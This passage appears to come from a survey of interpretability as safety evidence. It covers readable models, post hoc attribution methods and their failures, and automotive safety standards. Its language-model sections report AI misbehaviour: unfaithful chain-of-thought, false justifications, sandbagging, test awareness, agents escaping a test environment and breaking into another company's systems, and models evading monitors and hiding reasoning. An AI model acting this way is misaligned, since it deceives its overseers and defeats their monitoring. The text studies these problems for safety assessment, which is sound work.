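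A more basic problem is that gRoMA starts from images the network already classifies correctly and measures how often a disturbance makes the classification wrong. A braking system that missed one pedestrian in ten under perfect conditions could still do well, because the calculation would exclude the missed pedestrians. The certificate would therefore have to be reported with an ordinary miss rate. Used that way, with a more modest target, it could be a helpful measure of robustness. Levy and Perl do not present it as a substitute for explanation, which they leave to separate rules.

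### Rudin's argument for models people can read

Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* accepts much of the criticism of post hoc methods but rejects the remedy. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a user cannot tell whether the current case is among the other 10%. Rudin recommends using a model that needs no separate explanation.

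Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. A learning algorithm found a list of three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A defendant could quickly check those rules and notice if the court had the wrong number of offences on file. Whether the rules are fair is a separate question, but people can see the rules when they debate it.

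Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect such models to exist. For many data sets, many different models are almost equally accurate, and the larger this group, the more likely it is to include one that people can read. This argument is probabilistic and does not guarantee a readable model for any particular task. Rudin's policy proposal allows for this by ruling out black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable models performed on the same task.

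### Additive models and the pneumonia patients

A generalised additive model can be more flexible than a short list of rules and still be readable. To predict a probability p, such as a patient's risk of death, it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each x is one feature, such as age or blood pressure. Each f is a curve that the model learns from the data, and β₀ is a constant. Because the model only adds up the curves, a plot of each one shows that feature's full effect on the prediction. Developers can also add terms for pairs of features, f(xᵢ, xⱼ), and plot each as a coloured grid.

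Suppose, with invented numbers, that the constant is −3, an age of 80 adds 0.9 and asthma subtracts 0.5. The total is −2.6, which corresponds to a risk of about 7%. Without asthma, the total would be −2.1 and the risk about 11%. A doctor who saw this would want to know why asthma appeared to protect the patient.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a very similar case from the 1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. But another method, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment worked so well that their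 death rate was below average. If hospitals had used a model with this rule to decide whom to send home, patients could have died. The researchers decided not to use the network because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that nobody had noticed.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pair terms on records from about 14,000 pneumonia patients. Its plots again showed the asthma effect, along with similar effects for heart disease and chest pain. The developers could correct or remove a curve. The model's AUC-ROC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 for a random forest, a typical black box.

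This is a better example of a hidden fault than most, because ordinary testing could not have found it. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have scored well. London's rule is a partial reply, because the model had been validated for predicting deaths under usual treatment, and deciding who gets that treatment is a different task. But somebody has to notice the difference, and here a readable rule made it obvious.

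Readability has limits here too. The doctors recognised the asthma rule as absurd because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. They might have accepted an equally false rule about an unfamiliar blood test. Correcting a curve may also leave part of the effect hidden in related features, such as wheezing.

### Do readable models lose accuracy?

On tabular data, interpretable models often lose little accuracy. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This makes it more important that Jia and colleagues' ventilator study included no additive models, because one of them might have closed much of the gap between the network and logistic regression.

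The answer could change as black boxes improve. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat carefully tuned tree-based models on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. An average over 20 data sets is also a poor guide to any one of them, so a developer has to compare models on the task in question.

Images are different because a pixel has no fixed meaning. The age column in a hospital table always contains an age, so one curve for age makes sense. In the detector's images, the same pixel might show a wing in one frame and cloud in the next. An additive model of a one-megapixel image would have a million curves, and it would be inaccurate and unreadable. A useful model must first combine pixels into features such as edges and wings, and people find that part of a network hard to follow.

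Noise in the outcomes probably matters too. A patient's survival depends on much that is not in the record, which limits how accurate any model can be, and a simple model may already be close to that limit. There is almost never any doubt about whether a clear photograph contains an aircraft, so a more complex model can keep improving until it is nearly always right.

Rudin and colleagues have tried to make image models more readable. In *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), a network called ProtoPNet compares patches of a new image with typical patches from its training images and adds up the similarity scores. When recognising 200 species of bird, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than comparable black-box models. A user can see which wings the network matched, but not whether it matched them by shape, colour or the sky behind them, because a deep network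 still calculates the similarity. For the aircraft detector, this would be more informative than an unexplained box, but it would not rule out that the detector relies on vapour trails.

### What each view says to the other

Supporters of measured performance can reply to Rudin that a readable model can still be wrong. If a readable model misses 12 dangerous cases in every 1,000 and a network misses eight, choosing the readable model means missing four more, and whoever makes that choice should be able to say what benefit justifies this. Supporters could also point out that few people can follow 50 curves and their interactions, so clinicians on the ward may not understand a model that is readable in principle.

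Rudin could reply that the count of eight misses comes from test data, which may share the faults of the training data, as it did in the pneumonia case. The network's total harm is those eight misses plus any harm from patterns that nobody has seen, which no one can quantify. For tabular data, this seems to be the better argument. If an additive model is about as accurate, there is little reason to accept the extra uncertainty, and if it is clearly less accurate, the developers at least know how much accuracy they give up to be able to read it.

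Rudin's case is weaker for the aircraft detector, because no fully readable model performs nearly as well as a deep network on images. But the performance-first view is also incomplete here, because the detector has no table of correct answers to check against and flight tests cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates. Under that view, the most defensible course is to keep the detector in an advisory role, with an independent system as backup, until there is better evidence.

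Developers who have a table of data can train a readable model on it even if they deploy a neural network. The asthma rule came from a separate model trained on the same records as the network, and it revealed a danger in the data without explaining the network. Training a readable model takes little effort and does not depend on a post hoc method being faithful. The readable model cannot show that the network learned the same pattern, but it gives the developers a specific fault to test for.

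## Do interpretability methods report what the model does?

Developers found a problem in their data through the asthma rule, but certifiers may also want to know what the deployed network has learned. For that, they need an explanation that is faithful to that network. An additive model's plotted curves are faithful because they are the model, but someone has to check whether a post hoc explanation is faithful. Researchers have run such checks since at least 2018, and several popular methods have failed on questions that safety engineers need answered.

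### How the main methods work

SHAP divides the credit for one output among the input features. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their real values and the rest have baseline values, which usually come from the training data. This is equivalent to switching features from baseline to real values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when feature i is switched. For the 25 features of the ventilator model, an exact answer would require the model's output for about 34 million sets, so SHAP usually estimates it from a sample.

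LIME fits a local surrogate, a simple linear model that approximates the model being explained around one input. It makes many altered copies of that input, for example by hiding patches of an image, and runs the model being explained on all of them. It then fits the linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original input, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

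Gradient heat maps start from the derivative ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score S for "aircraft" would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Once a network is sure of its answer, small changes barely move the score, so important pixels can have gradients near zero. Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline image x̄, often a black one, to the real image:

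IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Other variants average the maps from several noisy copies of the input (SmoothGrad), discard negative gradients during backpropagation (Guided Backpropagation), or use the coarser feature maps of the last convolutional layer (GradCAM).

A counterfactual method searches for the input x′ that is closest to x but gives a different output. Because the method runs the model on x′, the developer knows that moving from x to x′ changes the output. But x′ may be unrealistic, and many other changes to x may also change the output.

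Feature visualisation helps to explain the network as a whole. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation of a chosen unit, usually with a penalty for unnatural patterns. The resulting image, which might resemble a wing, shows what activates the unit most strongly, but not what the unit contributes to processing an ordinary photograph. Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, altered networks so that the visualisations showed arbitrary pictures while the networks' behaviour on ordinary images hardly changed.

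Analysis of internal features looks for patterns across many neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the network's activations h and estimates the probability that one named thing, such as a vapour trail, is present:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Engineers fit w and b on labelled examples, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need engineers to name anything in advance. It learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of features, of which only a few should be active at once, by minimising

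‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fⱼ|

The rebuilt activations are ĥ, the strength of feature j is fⱼ, and λ sets the penalty for using many features. People then name each feature after studying the inputs that activate it.

Neither technique shows that the network uses the information found. A detector could represent a vapour trail internally without that representation affecting its output. To test this, engineers have to suppress or amplify the representation and see whether the output changes.

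### The same score for a vital sensor and a spare one

Suppose an alarm receives signals A and B from two sensors, each 1 if the sensor is firing and 0 if it is not. One version of the alarm sounds only when both sensors fire, and another sounds when at least one does. Both sensors are firing, so both versions sound. In the baseline, neither sensor fires.

There are two orders in which to switch the sensors on, and each counts for half. In the alarm that needs both, sensor A changes nothing if it comes first and sets off the alarm if it comes second:

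φ_A = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

In the alarm that needs either, sensor A sets off the alarm if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second:

φ_A = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

Sensor B also gets 0.5 each time. But if sensor A breaks, the alarm that needs both sensors stops working, while the other still sounds because it has a backup. Whether a design has a single point of failure is among the most important things an assessor could want to know. The Shapley values correctly divide credit between the sensors, but they don't show what happens when one breaks.

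The table compares several methods on the same two alarms. The signals are treated as continuous to allow for gradients. The alarm that needs both signals is max(0, A + B − 1), and the alarm that needs either is min(1, A + B).

| Method | Alarm that needs both | Alarm that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each sensor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
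| Local surrogate, all four combinations count equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Local surrogate, each changed sensor cuts a copy's weight to a quarter | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Smallest change that silences the alarm | Lose one sensor | Lose both sensors |

The two surrogate rows differ only in a setting that the user chooses. The plain gradient distinguishes the alarms, but a reader could take its zero to mean that the sensors don't matter, even though losing both would silence the alarm. Only the counterfactual in the last row answers the assessor's question directly.

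A developer could also measure the interaction between the sensors as v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither). This is +1 for the alarm that needs both sensors and −1 for the alarm that needs only one. The measure works well for two sensors, but the ventilator model has 300 pairs of features, and some effects involve three or more features.

Practitioners also see this kind of disagreement on real models. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that popular methods often ranked different features as the most important, and that the data scientists interviewed had no principled way to choose between them. A developer could therefore run several methods and report only the most reassuring result, unless the safety case specifies the method in advance.

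### Heat maps from networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew a new heat map at each step. By the end, the networks retained nothing they had learned, so a faithful map should have changed completely.

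Another test compared the heat maps of two networks, one trained on the correct image labels and the other on shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and a related method, Guided GradCAM, did not change however much of the network the team randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network.

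When the team took into account whether each pixel's effect was positive or negative, the correlation between the old and new Integrated Gradients maps fell to zero almost immediately. But the outline of a bird was still visible after the team had randomised several layers, so an engineer judging the map by eye could have accepted it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a map may outline that object whatever the weights are. The paper therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version. Developers have good reason to run the test on their own kind of images before they accept or reject a method.

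For the aircraft detector, the closest study is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), which applied both tests to networks that draw boxes around objects. The results varied with the type of detector and the class of object. A method that works for cars in one network may therefore not work for aircraft in another.

The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier built to map which patches of an image it relies on, and reports that the maps change greatly when the weights are random. Passing the test is necessary for a faithful map but far from sufficient. A program that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would also pass, because the speckles would change with the weights.

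### What attribution scores leave open

A harder test is whether a user can predict from an explanation how the model will respond to a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined methods with two properties that researchers often count as strengths:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output over the baseline.
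- **Linearity:** if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose a model rates an engine's risk from its temperature alone and gives one engine exactly the average rating. Completeness then forces the temperature's score to be zero, even if one more degree would sharply raise the rating.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to a feature near a given input, for instance that it rises or that it falls. For any rule that relies only on the feature scores,

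specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that a rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance that it correctly finds the behaviour absent. Each is measured on the model where it is lowest. A rule with 90% sensitivity can have at most 10% specificity. Ignoring the model and answering "yes" at random 90% of the time would also give 90% sensitivity and 10% specificity.

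The proof constructs models that have the same score but behave differently. Near the input, each model can fit any chosen hypothesis. Further away, around the baseline values, it can take whatever shape produces the required score. ReLU networks are flexible enough to do this, but linear models are not, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Training may rarely produce such awkward networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard data sets. For each one they trained ten networks, took 20 test inputs, and varied individual features by up to 10% of their range to see how the output responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing, both at finding which way to change a feature and at finding features that hardly mattered. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data.

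On images, every method performed about as well as guessing. But the experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature, while an engineer reading a heat map wants to know about a larger region, such as a wing or a trail. A map could be useless for single pixels and still point to the right region.

Even so, the theorem and the experiments together give strong reason not to infer from a low SHAP score that a model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. This often takes little effort. The ventilator team used DeepLIFT to argue that age and gender hardly mattered, but it could have changed the age in every record and counted how often the model's advice changed.

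### Planted faults and real shortcuts

Direct checks need a suspect, so the main hope for explanations is that they will reveal a cue that no one suspected.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with planted faults. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a false cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class. In the hand X-rays, they added the tag to images of children before puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to a clean image switched its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

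The researchers then compared explanations from faulty and sound networks. When they knew the cue and looked at images containing it, the heat maps could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When they looked only at images without the cue, they could not reliably tell the faulty networks from the sound ones. Heat maps also sometimes highlighted a cue that the network did not use, which makes them less useful even for raising suspicions.

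The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw only predictions, and others also saw heat maps, influential training examples or concept scores (which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes). No type of explanation helped people identify the faulty models if they had not been warned about false cues. When people had been warned, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible cues.

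*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. Its measurements suggest that explanations often do contain information about hidden cues, but in a form that people can't see. If so, a program that compares thousands of heat maps could find cues that an engineer looking at 20 would miss. That would be useful to developers, but the evidence would come from the program's measured detection rate, not from anyone's understanding of the maps.

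Interpretability methods have also had several well-known successes, though. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* and tested it on a classifier of wolves and huskies that they had deliberately trained on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. Of 27 students who saw the classifier's predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations clearly helped, but the cue was easy to see and almost half the students had already thought of it.

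*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) is better evidence because nobody had planted the fault it describes. Heat maps showed that an image classifier often recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. Ordinary testing had missed this because the test images had the same tags. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a car, it labelled the car a horse.

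Teams have also found shortcuts without an explanation method. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2019), Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to detect fractures on X-rays and obtained an AUC-ROC of 0.78. They built a test set in which fractures were equally common across patient types and hospital procedures, including scanner model. The score fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. A heat map would probably not have revealed this, because the scanner affects the whole image instead of leaving a single mark that the map could highlight.

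These findings are compatible. Heat maps can expose a cue that is visible, confined to one place and present in the images that people inspect. The vapour trail meets all three conditions, so heat maps are well suited to finding it. A detector's reliance on the slight blur of one camera would be much harder to find this way, and a rebalanced test set would be the better tool.

### Internal features in published safety assessments

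The largest change since 2025 is that language model developers have begun to use internal features in their published safety assessments, usually with an intervention that tests whether the feature affects the model's behavior.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how an Anthropic model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schools teach, which the internal analysis showed was wrong. The tracing method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, which is too few for a general claim about a model's behaviour.

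Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes a practical use of similar tools. The model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. When the team suppressed internal features linked to this suspicion, harmful behaviour became somewhat more common in some scenarios. An ordinary test score could not have shown that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

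In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model with a hidden flaw and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and all found it. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. The experiment is close to the blind trial that EASA could require for a detector. However, the successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the result does not show how much their analysis of internal features contributed.

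Results were weaker in a harder trial that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025. The testers tried ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform, but could not reliably separate these models from ordinary ones. Probes were more promising than black-box testing, but raised false alarms.

OpenAI now uses probes in routine monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of a system that also includes a model that reviews activity and an agent that investigates. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into another company's systems. In the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after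 the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. That is impressive for the system as a whole, but the account does not separate the probes' contribution from that of the layers that read the agents' text and actions.

### Does written reasoning still reveal what a model does?

Many language models write out a chain of thought, working through a problem in text before they answer or act. This looks like the ideal explanation because it is in plain language and appears before the decision. It already supports formal safety arguments. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

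The usual test of faithfulness resembles the planted-cue tests for image networks. Researchers add a hint to a question, then check whether it changes the answer and whether the written reasoning mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) summarises an Anthropic experiment from April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

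Those percentages may make written reasoning look worse than it is. Exame also describes July 2026 work by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

Written reasoning can also be useful when it is incomplete. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors generally did better when they read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more revealing. These findings are consistent with a modest role for written reasoning in a safety case, as a way to look for problems.

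Recent results suggest that even this role is becoming less secure. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

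Suppose a maintenance assistant recommends delaying a repair, and a good engineer would need ten minutes to reach the same view. A model that can do only six minutes' worth of human work without writing out its reasoning would probably have to write some of it down. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth could reach the decision first and write a plausible account afterwards. The comparison is rough because the six- and 40-minute estimates come from mathematics problems.

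AISI also found recent models better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports a similar trend in OpenAI's tests. When told to change how it reasoned in texts of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking, did so only 16.1% and 1.7% of the time. In simulations, some recent models were also better than earlier ones at avoiding detection by monitors.

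Wang and colleagues looked for the causes using two indirect measures, how well a model solves problems without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Models that had learned to predict text more accurately were better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes in architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase control. Because developers pursue most of these changes to make models more capable, OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less revealing as models improve.

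A model's control over the text does not reliably predict what a reader will miss. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on six evaluations and found that the link between control and monitorability depended on the task and the evaluation. The evidence about unwritten reasoning is more worrying for a safety case, because the relevant steps may never appear in the text.

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. This training improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less revealing. Nobody has yet shown that it is enough to offset the trend in the largest models.

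Plausible written reasoning can make a reviewer worse at detecting violations. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. The published account doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference, and the result conflicts with the general pattern that Guan and colleagues found. Developers still have good reason to measure whether written reasoning helps in each use, instead of assuming that it does.

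### A test that could qualify a method

A method should count as safety evidence only for a stated claim about a stated model, and only after a test that it could have failed. Suppose the claim is that the aircraft detector does not rely on vapour trails or similar cues. The developers could qualify a heat-map method in four steps:

1. They randomise the detector's weights and compare the maps on their own images. If the maps hardly change, they reject the method.
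2. They run the blind trial suggested earlier as a way to strengthen EXP-03, with faulty and sound copies of the detector. An outside team chooses the false cues, including some that are invisible to the eye.
3. The engineers apply the method to the real detector and write down what they expect to happen if they remove each highlighted cue. They then edit the images and run the detector. To check that the editing itself has no effect, they also paint over an equal area of empty sky.
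4. They repeat the relevant steps whenever the model, the method or the ODD changes.

The number of copies needed depends on the strength of the claim. To show with 95% confidence that engineers find at least 90% of faults of the kinds tested, the trial needs 29 faulty copies with no misses (the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is no more than 0.05), or 46 with one miss. Showing with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 10% takes 29 sound copies with no false alarms. Training 58 detectors is expensive but feasible. For a large language model, developers could plant the faults by briefly retraining copies of a finished model.

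The trial also has to include engineers who see only the test results. If they find as many faulty copies as engineers who also use the method, the method has added nothing, however faithful it is. The edited images in the third step would still be evidence even if the heat map that led to them turned out to be unfaithful.

Written reasoning needs a similar trial, in which reviewers with and without access to the text look for planted violations. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes tracking five conditions that must all hold for such monitoring to work, so that developers can see which one fails first. The trial should use the model version that will go into service, because one new model raised the limit on unwritten reasoning from six minutes to 40. It should also use realistic tasks. Exame reports that six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected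 a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined.

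## Do explanations supply the evidence that road-vehicle standards ask for?

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still not provide the evidence a safety standard requires. If a standard requires engineers to show why a car braked on an empty road, an accurate ranking of the features that most influenced the model's output may not be enough. Car industry standards are useful for examining this mismatch because they describe step by step how a weakness in a component leads to harm.

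### What the three standards cover

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to learned components in cars:

- ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed memory chip or a programming error.
- ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, because the specification has a gap or the technology is not good enough.
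- ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts the other two to components that use AI.

Developers use ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge, recommends first deciding which parts of a system can stay under ISO 26262 and which need ISO/PAS 8800.

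ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for the vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The standard describes such events as a chain:

1. A triggering condition occurs. Here it is whatever makes the sign look like a vehicle, perhaps a low sun behind it.
2. The condition activates a functional insufficiency, such as a classifier that is not accurate enough.
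3. The classifier gives a wrong output.
4. The car behaves hazardously by braking.
5. Harm follows if, for instance, another car is close behind and its driver can't stop in time.

Clause 6.7.1 of ISO/PAS 8800 describes a similar chain for AI components, and clause 13.3 requires a safety analysis that identifies the errors, faults and insufficiencies in that chain. Several other clauses create a need for explanation.

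| Clause | What engineers have to do | What an explanation could supply |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, clause 6 | Identify hazards and evaluate the risk | How much a condition raises the risk |
| ISO 21448, clause 7 | Analyse possible insufficiencies and triggering conditions | A list of conditions that set off errors |
| ISO 21448, clause 13 | Watch for problems in service and resolve them | Whether an incident had a known trigger |
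| ISO/PAS 8800, clause 11 | Find insufficiencies in the data sets | Which conditions the data lack |
| ISO/PAS 8800, clause 13 | Identify AI errors and what lies behind them | The chain from trigger to error |
| ISO/PAS 8800, clause 14 | Evaluate risks that emerge on the road | Where in the system the fault lies |

These clauses set outcomes and mostly leave the method to the developer, but a few passages mention interpretability directly. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data rather than artefacts, and a developer can make this a pass/fail criterion. An August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 lists saliency maps as a possible safety measure, but in an informative annex, which developers do not have to follow.

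### Association, intervention and counterfactual

In *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), four researchers at NVIDIA, which develops self-driving technology, compare what the standards require with what explanation methods produce. They argue that the standards require evidence of causes, while the most popular methods report only associations.

The argument relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question. In an invented example, a car brakes late in 10% of encounters at night and 2% by day, whether or not it is raining. Half of all encounters happen in rain, and 80% of those are at night, compared with 20% of the dry ones.

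- **Association:** how often does the car brake late when it is raining? The answer is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%, against 3.6% when it is dry. Rain looks dangerous.
- **Intervention:** how often would the car brake late if somebody made it rain in every encounter? Half of all encounters are at night, so the answer is

P(late | do(rain)) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

and it is also 6% if somebody keeps every road dry. Rain has no effect, and the real cause is darkness.

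- **Counterfactual:** the car braked late on one particular wet night. Would it have braked in time if that same night had been dry? To answer this, an engineer needs a model of how that event came about.

An engineer who relied on the association might fit better wipers to a car that needed better headlights.

Engineers can in principle use a structural causal model (SCM) to answer all three questions. An SCM is a graph of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and an equation that calculates each variable from its direct causes. Engineers can draw the graph from their own knowledge or use an algorithm to infer it from data, but the answers are reliable only if the arrows are correct.

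### Nineteen criteria and six kinds of method

Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria for explanatory evidence from the three ISO standards and AMLAS. They assigned four to hazard identification, two to safety requirements, three to data management, one to model development, two to verification, three to runtime monitoring and four to incident investigation.

They then scored six classes of method on every criterion. A method gets two points if its type of output satisfies the criterion, one if it partly does and none if it doesn't. For example, one criterion for hazard identification is a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. An SCM satisfies this because it consists of arrows. A counterfactual explanation partly satisfies it because it covers one path at a time. SHAP fails because it outputs a ranked list, which has no arrows, however accurate the ranking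 is.

| Method class | Output | Satisfies | Partly | Fails | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM | Graph of causes and effects | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | An effect traced to its causes | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A changed input with a different result | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | The driving model's own written reasons | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
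| SHAP | Ranked list of features | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| GradCAM | Heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

For each stage, the team compared the better of the two causal methods (SCM and causal tracing) with the best of the other four. Hazard identification has four criteria: a directed chain, a measured effect size, control of confounding (such as the link between rain and darkness above), and a list of triggering conditions. The SCM satisfies all four and gets 8 points. The best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, gets 3. The gap is

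(8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%

The team calls causal methods necessary wherever the gap is at least 30%. Incident investigation and data management also meet this threshold, each with a gap of 50%. At the other four stages, non-causal methods do as well as causal methods or better.

By design, this scoring does not measure whether the output is correct. An SCM whose arrows are all wrong would still get 8 out of 8 for hazard identification. Priyadershi and colleagues therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for compliance, and they ran an experiment that shows how large the difference can be.

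### The test on 1,996 driving clips

The experiment used a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and produces a planned path along with written reasons for it. It also used 1,996 clips of real driving, each in its original form and in 39 disturbed versions. The seven kinds of disturbance were extra brightness, darkness, image noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a partly covered sensor.

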